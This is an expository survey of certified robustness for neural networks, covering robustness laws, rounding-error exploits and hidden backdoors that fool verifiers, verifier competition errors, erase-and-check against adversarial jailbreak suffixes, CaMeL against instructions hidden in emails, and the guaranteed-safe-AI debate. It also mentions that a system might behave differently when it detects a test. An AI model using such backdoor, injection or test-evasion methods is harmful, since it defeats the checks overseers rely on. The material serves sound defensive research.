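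Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real data but call the comparison highly speculative. In experiments by Madry and others on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If MNIST's 60,000 training images effectively vary along 15 to 150 dimensions, the law's estimate of nd parameters is between 1 and 10 million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. The rough agreement on MNIST is weak support for the law, which concerns ℓ2 distance and training error, because the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images.

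Later evidence suggests that network size is often not the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks reached almost perfect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and failed mainly on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that their law does not apply to a network that stops learning before it memorises noise. Making a network deeper does little to avoid the law. Their bound for deep networks has an extra factor for the number of layers, but this factor nearly disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate.

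Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption. For arbitrary data in a bounded space, their bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. This is too weak to matter for a network with more parameters than training examples. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) for functions that fit the data, however many parameters those functions have. It holds because many points in a small space must lie close together, and noise can give neighbours different labels. For 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is 1.004 when d = 3,072 and 2.95 when d = 10, so this bound matters only for low-dimensional data or vast datasets. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one by Das and others from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

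### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on unmodified images. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can avoid this trade-off. Each input has one strong feature that equals the label, 1 or −1, with 95% probability, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. Their sum has a mean of 300 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 can shift every mean from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, after which the sign matches only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy and resists the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on this kind of task has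 at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap, whereas those in image datasets are well separated. The attack also shifts the weak features so far that they favour the other label by odds of tens of millions to one, so an ideal observer would change the answer too. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) note that the theorem defines any departure from the original label as an error. If an error instead means a wrong label for the altered input, the conflict largely disappears.

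The trade-off on real images must then have another cause. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved test accuracy. These results are evidence that current training generalises badly, but they do not prove that a better method would remove the whole loss of accuracy.

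A classifier with the largest possible certificates in one norm can have small ones in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that when two classes lie on spheres with the same centre, the best boundary for ℓ2 differs from the best one for ℓ∞. With radii 1 and 3 in 100 dimensions, the best ℓ2 boundary is a sphere of radius 2, at ℓ2 distance 1 from both classes. The best ℓ∞ boundary comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere in places, and this distance shrinks roughly as 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

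### The data and computation that learning requires

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main setting, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with opposite centres.

Suppose the centres have 10,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and noise of standard deviation 5 is added to every coordinate. A single labelled example, used as the weights of a linear classifier, gives about 99.99% accuracy, because the noise averages out across the coordinates. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and most of that sum comes from noise. The attack lowers the score by about 10,200 from an average of 10,000, so the classifier is wrong about half the time. If the weights are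 the average of 100 examples, their noise is ten times smaller. The same attack lowers the score by only about 2,500, and the classifier is almost always right.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in this setting every learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, which is 100 here, for robust accuracy, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The result depends on the distribution, since they found that a suitable nonlinear classifier needs no such increase for a similar task with binary features.

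Computation can be a barrier even with enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that if a robust classifier exists, a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify one. They also built a task for which a simple linear classifier is accurate and easy to learn, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data can find a robust classifier. Many standard methods learn only from such averages. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that image classification is hard in this way.

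### What the theorems leave possible

Existing certificates are evidence that photographs do not behave like points spread evenly over a sphere. If ImageNet images were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 0.5√n and no label covered more than half of it, fewer than one image in 100 million could be more than an ℓ2 distance of 3 from a change of label, whatever the classifier. Randomized smoothing proves robustness at that distance for 12% to 29% of test images, which would be impossible under those assumptions.

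A classifier that can abstain is also exempt from theorems that assume every point gets a label. It could label only points near the data and leave the rest of the cube unlabelled. Shafahi and colleagues warn that an attacker could then push inputs into the unlabelled part, so abstaining prevents wrong answers but doesn't guarantee useful ones.

Some limits on the radius apply to every classifier. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two images with different correct labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, so no classifier can be correct and robust on both beyond half that distance, 0.106. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, is far below this limit, and none of the theorems explains why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius is still only about 40%.

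## What a certificate leaves uncovered

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. Anyone who relies on it also assumes that the computer evaluates this function accurately, that the program issuing the certificate has no bugs, and that the set contains the altered inputs that will occur in practice. Researchers have found cases where each of these assumptions fails.

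### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's values as real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 digits, too few to store 2²⁴ + 1, which it rounds to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, different methods of computing the same convolution give outputs that differ enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

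Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to exploit rounding error in neural network verification. They searched for inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary of a trained network, where even a small rounding error can make a complete verifier's proof wrong. Some of these inputs disproved the verifier's robustness claims. Jia and Rinard also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

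Rounding can also inflate the certified radius. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is exactly |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, but a program that rounds the result up gets a radius that extends past the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that found adversarial examples inside such radii, with success rates above 50% on random linear classifiers and 15% on an MNIST network. The size of each perturbation was also measured in floating point, and with exact measurement the rates were lower but not zero. The proposed defence is interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

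Careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough if the deployed network rounds differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in an MNIST network that change its output depending on the computer running it. One backdoor uses a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. With this backdoor, the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another backdoor responds to the order of additions. On a graphics card running PyTorch, the network with that backdoor had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

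Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including an earlier form of α,β-CROWN. All ten missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order backdoors, although that order backdoor never took effect in the eight environments they tried. Interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed network if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the network. If the order can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware, a verifier has to find the worst order, which the team suspects is NP-hard. Their attacks require control of the weights, so they matter most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

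### A certifier with its own proof

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a Lipschitz certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. In the process, Tobler and colleagues found bugs in Leino and colleagues' implementation of their abstaining classifier.

To exploit one bug in the certification software, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel out, so the network remained as fragile as before, but the software reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the software had certified all 8,682.

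A safeguard against division by zero made the software underestimate some Lipschitz constants. To find a layer's constant, the software repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and divides the result by its length. The programmers had added 10⁻⁹ to that length. When the weights are very small, the length itself is below 10⁻⁹, so each division leaves the vector too short, which lowers the computed constant. A second bug made the software certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary.

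The method, called power iteration, can give unsafe certificates even without bugs. It estimates the constant as the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ for its current vector v. The true constant is the largest such ratio over all vectors, so the estimate never exceeds it, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate too large. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the constant is 2. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, but starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1.

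The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above. It replaces M by MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. In the example, this gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. The program certified 95.74% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, almost the same as the older software's 95.76%. It is slower because it calculates with exact fractions. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

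Using exact fractions prevents rounding errors in the certifier's calculation, but the network still makes them when it runs. The certified radius from a Lipschitz method is usually smaller than the true radius, and this slack may be enough to cover the network's rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from the verified certifier for all three of its original networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificates.

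The result changed when Murray altered an MNIST network's weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, this makes almost no difference to the scores and none to the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. Many such errors add up. The network still had 98.33% accuracy. The verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them an attack found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. A similar CIFAR-10 network had 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

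Murray then built a certifier that requires the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus a proved limit on rounding errors anywhere in the ball. The limit becomes tighter if the certifier can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure some of the errors. The table shows the certified accuracy of 32-bit networks.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | Using measured errors |
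|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from inputs that are long compared with the radius. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters lost less than one point. No network lost anything in 64-bit arithmetic, but the certifier could not certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, which many large networks use.

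### Wrong verdicts and checkable proofs

Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough idea of how often verifiers are wrong. Ladner and colleagues list each tool's incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, on the main track's 3,373 instances. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

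These counts can miss false proofs because the organisers normally accept a claimed proof if no other tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark, SoundnessBench, to catch such errors using networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted one if its input exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside those limits. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned full points,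 but the organisers did not use the result to penalise another tool's proof.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to supply evidence that a simpler program can check. To check a counterexample, this program only has to run the network. For a proof that no counterexample exists, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree that follows the verifier's splits, with evidence at each leaf that the case is impossible. Only linear constraints remain at a leaf, so the Farkas lemma guarantees a short proof that they cannot all hold. For example, x + y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 conflict, because adding the last two gives x + y ≤ 2. The verifier finds which multiples of the constraints to add, so the checker only has to add them.

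The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the built-in checker of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses floating point. Other researchers have checked Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language suited to proving programs correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker for neural network verification, based on the Farkas lemma. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format, so that an independent program can check them. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

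Proof size is the main obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the proof size, can grow exponentially with the number of units. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A checked proof would rule out a wrong result caused by a bug in the verifier, but if the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, the deployed network could still behave differently.

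### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Certificates use a norm ball to approximate the set of changes that should not matter. The approximation is poor because the ball leaves out some of those changes and can include others that do matter. Suppose a sticker covers 5 × 5 pixels of a 32 × 32 colour photograph of a stop sign and changes each of their 75 values by 0.5. A driver would still recognise the sign. But the change has an ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √75, or about 4.3, which is about 31 times the usual certified radius of 36/255. Its ℓ∞ size is about 16 times the usual 8/255, so no certificate at either radius covers it.

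An attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. In 2020 Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein smoothly changed the colours of images. The changes were hard to notice but much larger than the certified radius. The classifiers mislabelled the new images, and the wrong labels received certificates with large radii. These certificates were valid, since nearby images also got the wrong label.

Balls can also be so large that they include images people would put in a different class. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people saw a different class in some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, although no pixel had changed by more than 8/255. In 2020, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with certified MNIST classifiers. They altered images within the certified radius so that people read a different digit, while the classifier's output provably stayed the same.

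Researchers have therefore proved robustness to other kinds of change. Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but rotating an image requires interpolating new pixel values from the old ones, and these depend on the angle in a complicated way. Linyi Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) used smoothing to certify many closely spaced angles, then proved that the certified balls cover the images at all the angles between them. On ImageNet they certified 30.4% accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

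In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small area of the image completely. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers part of the image with a mask and tries a set of positions, at least one of which hides the whole patch. If all the masked images get the same label, it returns that label. If one gets a different label, the program adds a second mask to that image, trying each position in turn, and adopts the different label only if it stays the same every time. When the classifier is correct for every pair of masks, a wrong label cannot pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The method certified 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

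Certificates for camera motion cover much smaller changes. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP tests networks that recognise indoor objects under camera movements such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. The benchmark describes each movement by the lowest and highest values each pixel takes. These ranges also allow images that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be physically impossible.

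Some changes to an image have no simple formula, but a second network can learn them from examples. Another VNN-COMP benchmark feeds an MNIST classifier with images from a generator trained to slant handwritten digits. The verifier checks every image the generator can produce from a ball of codes. The leading tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. Such a proof covers real slanted handwriting only as far as the generator imitates it accurately.

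### Certifying the next input

A certified accuracy of 95.4% on 10,000 MNIST images has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points for new digits from the same source, but it guarantees nothing for digits from a different scanner. A system in use can instead certify each input as it arrives, if certification is fast enough. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, whereas branch and bound can take minutes and smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network.

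A certificate for the received input is useful even if an attacker has already altered that input. If the change was smaller than ε, the original input lies within ε of the received one, so the certificate guarantees that the attack did not change the network's label, even though the system never saw the original.

The certificate still does not show that the label is right. Murray's results for the real-number certifier imply that 99.6% of certified answers on MNIST are correct, compared with 98.4% of all answers. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 78% and 58%. A certificate is therefore evidence of correctness on these test sets, but more than a fifth of the certified CIFAR-10 answers are wrong.

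When certification fails, the answer may still be robust. If the classifier abstains, as Leino and colleagues' does, the rest of the system could try a slower verifier, ask a person or switch to a simpler and more cautious program. This is practical only if failures are rare. On CIFAR-10, the certifier fails on 54% of images, so the fallback would handle more than half of them. An attacker could also cause failures on purpose, as with smoothing.

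### Text and language models

Language models are hard to certify partly because of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens (words or parts of words). According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and attention replaces that list with a weighted average of the lists for all the tokens. In the usual version, the weight of each token is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its list with the list being replaced.

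Suppose there are three tokens with one number each: s, t and −t. The new value of the first token is

(s·e^(s²) + t·e^(st) − t·e^(−st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st) + e^(−st)).

When dot-product self-attention is applied to three tokens with the values s, t and −t, the output for the first token is the average of all three, weighted by the softmax of their products with s. At s = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. The slope with respect to s is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. A tiny change to s shifts weight from −t to t, and because t can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in 2021, and obtained a finite constant by replacing the dot product with a formula based on distance. Limiting the size of the tokens also gives a finite constant, but in this example it grows with the square of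 the limit.

Text also lacks an agreed measure of distance. "The treatment is safe" and "The treatment is not safe" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning.

One option is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) certified robustness to such edits with a form of randomized smoothing that deletes symbols at random instead of adding noise. If each symbol is deleted with probability p and two texts differ by r edits, all the differences disappear with probability at least p^r, leaving identical texts. A class's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.995 and a share of 99%, the class keeps its majority for up to 134 edits. On a malware detector, where the symbols are bytes, they reported a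 certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128. Ordinary sentences would rarely remain understandable with 99.5% of their symbols deleted.

The safeNLP benchmark measures change in a space of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Its designers took sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generated misspellings and paraphrases of each. A language model converted every version to an embedding of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around each sentence's versions. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier with 128 hidden units gives every point in a box the same label. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

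The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that makes the embeddings. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Many points inside the box correspond to no sentence, so the counterexamples are weak evidence that a real message would fool the classifier.

Defences without proofs have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. For large language models, the available guarantees mostly concern the software around the model. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed erase-and-check, a certified defence against harmful requests that end in a string designed to defeat a safety filter. It runs the filter on the whole prompt and on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version as harmful, erase-and-check rejects the prompt. One of these versions is the original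 request without the added string, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, erase-and-check will also reject it with any string of up to d tokens added to the end.

This guarantee depends on the filter detecting the plain request, and it does not cover rewording. It also requires a lot of computation if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 200 tokens with up to three inserted, the filter would have to check about 1.3 million versions.

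CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects AI agents from instructions hidden in emails or web pages. One language model turns the user's request into a program before receiving any untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a security policy. The hidden instructions cannot change the program, even if they change the output of a model that reads them. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Its guarantee covers how data flows, not whether the data is accurate, so an instruction hidden in an email could still make a summary of that email false.

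Verification methods are still far from handling large language models. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026's benchmark for classifying small images had at most 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by the NeuralSAT team that works towards relaxations for large GPT models. No published proof covers the general behaviour of a commercial language model.

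### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees from small changes in the input to an AI system's effects on the world. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes what the system's actions would cause, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

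Supporters argue that tests cannot cover every situation a powerful system will meet, and that the system might behave differently when it detects a test. They also expect AI to do much of the proving. A small, trusted program can check a proof however it was found, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In Murray's work, a small-scale example, Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the proofs in the proof checker Rocq, while Murray audited the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems.

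The approach already works for simple control systems. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP combines a controller, the equations of the system it controls and a learned description of the safe states into one network. The verifier must show that every state described as safe meets the safety limits and that the system never leaves this set of states. The systems have two to six variables, and the leading tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

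Critics doubt that this can extend to the harms people fear most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself. To prove a new molecule harmless, for example, someone would need accurate rules for how it acts in the human body and detailed measurements of the bodies concerned. Neither exists, and Dickson does not expect AI to supply them soon. The rounding attacks support his objection, since many verifiers inaccurately modeled even the computer running the network, and a computer is far simpler than a human body.

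Dalrymple and colleagues reply that where knowledge is incomplete, a world model can be cautious and allow for every outcome that the evidence does not exclude. That caution may restrict a controller with known equations very little, but for a system that can write any text or carry out any research, a model broad enough to be safe might rule out nearly everything useful. The specification is also hard to write, because "safe" has a precise meaning for a robot arm that must stay out of a marked area, but nobody has yet defined it precisely for advice to millions of people.

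## Would a geometric description of a network yield guarantees?

Every certificate is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. It is therefore tempting to describe the whole boundary once, using the weights, and then read off the robust radius at any input. This plan depends on five premises:

1. Robustness at an input is the distance from that input to the decision boundary.
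2. A program can derive a description of the boundary from the weights.
3. The description is small enough to store and quick to query.
4. Training can give the boundary a shape that is easy to describe.
5. The distance it measures is the one that matters in use.

### What the weights determine

With two classes, the first premise follows from the definitions. With more classes, the scores of classes A and B can be equal at a point where a third class C beats both, and such a point is not on the decision boundary. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that a search for the nearest boundary point does not need to exclude these points. Suppose the network labels x as A, and C beats both A and B at some point where A and B tie. On the straight line from x to that point, C must tie with A at a point closer to x. The nearest tie between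 A and any other class therefore always lies on the decision boundary.

The second premise is also true, but it gives little reason to expect guarantees, because the weights already describe the boundary exactly. For a network with a million parameters, they take up about 4 megabytes. A program can check in one run whether a given point is on the boundary, but it cannot quickly find the nearest boundary point.

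A purely geometric description can have the same defect. Froese and colleagues describe networks with a single hidden layer and no constants this way. Each hidden unit corresponds to a line segment from the origin. The segments of units with positive output weights add up to one polytope, and the segments of units with negative output weights add up to another. The first polytope fits inside the second if and only if the network's output is never positive.

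One example is f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The first two units give the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), whose sum is a square. The third unit gives the square's diagonal. The square is not contained in its diagonal, so f is positive somewhere; for instance, f(1, −1) = 1. The diagonal is contained in the square, so −f is never positive.

The two polytopes together need only one segment per hidden unit, so the description is no larger than the network. But deciding whether one such polytope contains another is coNP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove that checking every corner is essentially the best general method, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

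### Building once and querying often

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose a program could turn any ReLU network into a description in polynomial time, then use that description to find the robust radius at any input, also in polynomial time. Together, the two steps would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so every problem in NP could be solved that quickly. If that is impossible, then either building the description or querying it must be slow for some networks.

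A single network can contain a vast number of hard problems, so a slow build may not be acceptable even though it happens only once. For example, a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables is a selection from 1,293,600 possible clauses. An engineer could construct a ReLU network with one input per possible clause, which switches that clause on or off, and 100 more inputs for the truth values. The network outputs "yes" if the truth values satisfy every selected clause, and penalty terms keep the output at "no" when the values are far from 0 and 1.

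Each switch is off near 0 and on near 2, so a change of 0.5 doesn't affect it. Each truth value starts at 0.5, so a change of 0.5 can make it 0 or 1. The network outputs "no" at the starting input, and it is robust there at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 only if no truth values satisfy the selected formula. Every formula with 100 variables corresponds to a different starting input of the same network. Anyone with a description that allowed quick queries could therefore solve all these formulas quickly, even if the description had taken centuries to build.

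For n variables, the size of this network grows roughly as n³. If all such networks had polynomial-size descriptions that could be queried in polynomial time, polynomial-size circuits could solve every problem in NP. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever harder classes of problems above NP, would then collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that it does not. If they are right, some of these networks have no polynomial-size description that can be queried in polynomial time, however long one spends building it.

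Approximating the radius is still hard. If the switches sit at 0 and 200 and flip near 100, the robust radius is below 0.5 when the formula has a solution and above 99 when it has none, so a description accurate to within a factor of 100 would still show whether the formula has a solution. Similarly, Froese and colleagues prove that the maximum of the network's output is NP-hard to approximate within any factor.

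Listing all of a network's linear regions is feasible when the network has few inputs. One hidden layer of 100 units creates at most 5,051 regions for two inputs, which a program can easily list. The maximum rises to about 79 million for five inputs and about 19 trillion for ten.

A better method might take much longer as the number of input variables grows, but only moderately longer as the network grows. Such methods exist for some geometric questions. For example, checking whether a network with one hidden layer and d input variables ever gives the same output for two different inputs takes about (d + 1)^d steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. For five input variables, the first factor is 7,776, however many units the network has.

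Froese and colleagues show that verification almost certainly has no method of this kind. They start from the problem of finding k points in a graph, one of each of k colours, that are all linked to one another. Every known method takes a number of steps that grows as the size of the graph raised to a power that depends on k. They translate this problem into verifying a network with one hidden layer, where the number of inputs grows in proportion to k. A verifier that kept the number of inputs out of the exponent would therefore also solve the graph problem without k in the exponent. With more hidden layers, they can translate problems that researchers believe are even harder.

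### What hardness leaves open

These theorems apply to networks designed to be difficult to verify, such as the clause network, which nobody would train for a useful task. Trained networks vary widely in how much verifiers can prove about them. Verifiers leave very few images undecided on some networks from certified training, but can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. No theorem predicts where a given trained network will fall between these extremes.

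A description may also be useful without being accurate everywhere, as long as it never overstates the radius. The best example is the Lipschitz constant L, a single number that applies to every query. Froese and colleagues prove that computing L exactly is NP-hard in general, even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers it is NP-hard even to approximate L within a constant factor. Networks with orthogonal layers are designed to avoid this problem.

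Estimating a network's average robustness takes far less information than a full description of its geometry would contain. If an exact verifier determines whether the network is robust at each of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs, the resulting estimate of true robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points, even though the network has too many linear regions to list. But the estimate does not guarantee that the network will be robust at the next input.

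The remaining way out is to choose an architecture whose geometry is simple by design.

### One convex class

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) considers tasks where attackers want only one kind of misclassification. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate email and never the reverse, so only the label "spam" needs certificates. The paper's network computes a single score g, a convex function that is positive for this sensitive class. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

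The network is guaranteed to be convex because the weights between its hidden layers and into its output must be non-negative. ReLU is convex and never decreases, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. The inputs with g ≤ 0, which get the other label, therefore form a convex region, with no dents or holes.

The certificate uses the fact that a convex function never drops below its tangent plane. Starting from an input x in the sensitive class, the score cannot reach 0 within a distance of

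g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient at x. As with a linear classifier, the denominator is the gradient's length for ℓ2 and the sum of its absolute values for ℓ∞. For ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, it is the largest absolute value. For example, let g(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. At (2, 0), the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the ℓ2 certificate is 0.75. The true distance to the boundary, a circle of radius 1, is 1. A Lipschitz certificate would give nothing here, since the slope of g has no upper limit.

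For this class, a program can also compute the exact radius of an input outside the convex region in polynomial time, because finding the nearest point of a convex region is a convex optimisation problem. For an input inside the region, a certificate requires the largest value of g over the perturbation ball. If the ball is a polytope, g takes its largest value at a corner, because g is convex. An ℓ1 ball around an MNIST digit has 1,568 corners, so a program could check them all, but an ℓ∞ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴. Even in this simple geometry, the difficulty depends on the norm and on which side of the boundary the input lies.

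A single convex region fits some tasks poorly, so Pfrommer and colleagues first convert the image x into the features x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is the average colour in the dataset. The score is convex in these features but not necessarily in the pixels. This conversion can stretch ℓ2 distances by a factor of up to √2, so the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

Without the extra features, the networks reached high accuracy at telling handwritten 3s from 8s and at recognising one family of malware. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the network without these features classified only 73.4% of its own training images correctly. Pfrommer and colleagues could not reconstruct any of the cat images as a weighted average of dog images, so a convex region can contain all the dogs and none of the cats. A convex network that classifies every training image correctly must therefore exist, but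 training did not find it.

They also prove that random points in two classes are certain to be separable in this way if there are at least as many inputs as points. That does not explain the result for photographs, because there are 10,000 cat and dog images and each has only 3,072 inputs.

Certifying a cat or dog image took 0.0018 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for randomized smoothing. A single α,β-CROWN query took 9.1 seconds on a smaller network. The ℓ1 certificates matched or exceeded all rivals' certificates, and on malware they were about 100 times as large as those from smoothing. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates were comparable to rivals' but not the best.

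### Lattices of linear functions

A two-level lattice network takes the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions, then outputs the largest of these minimums. Any function a ReLU network can compute can be written in this form. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier that uses this form.

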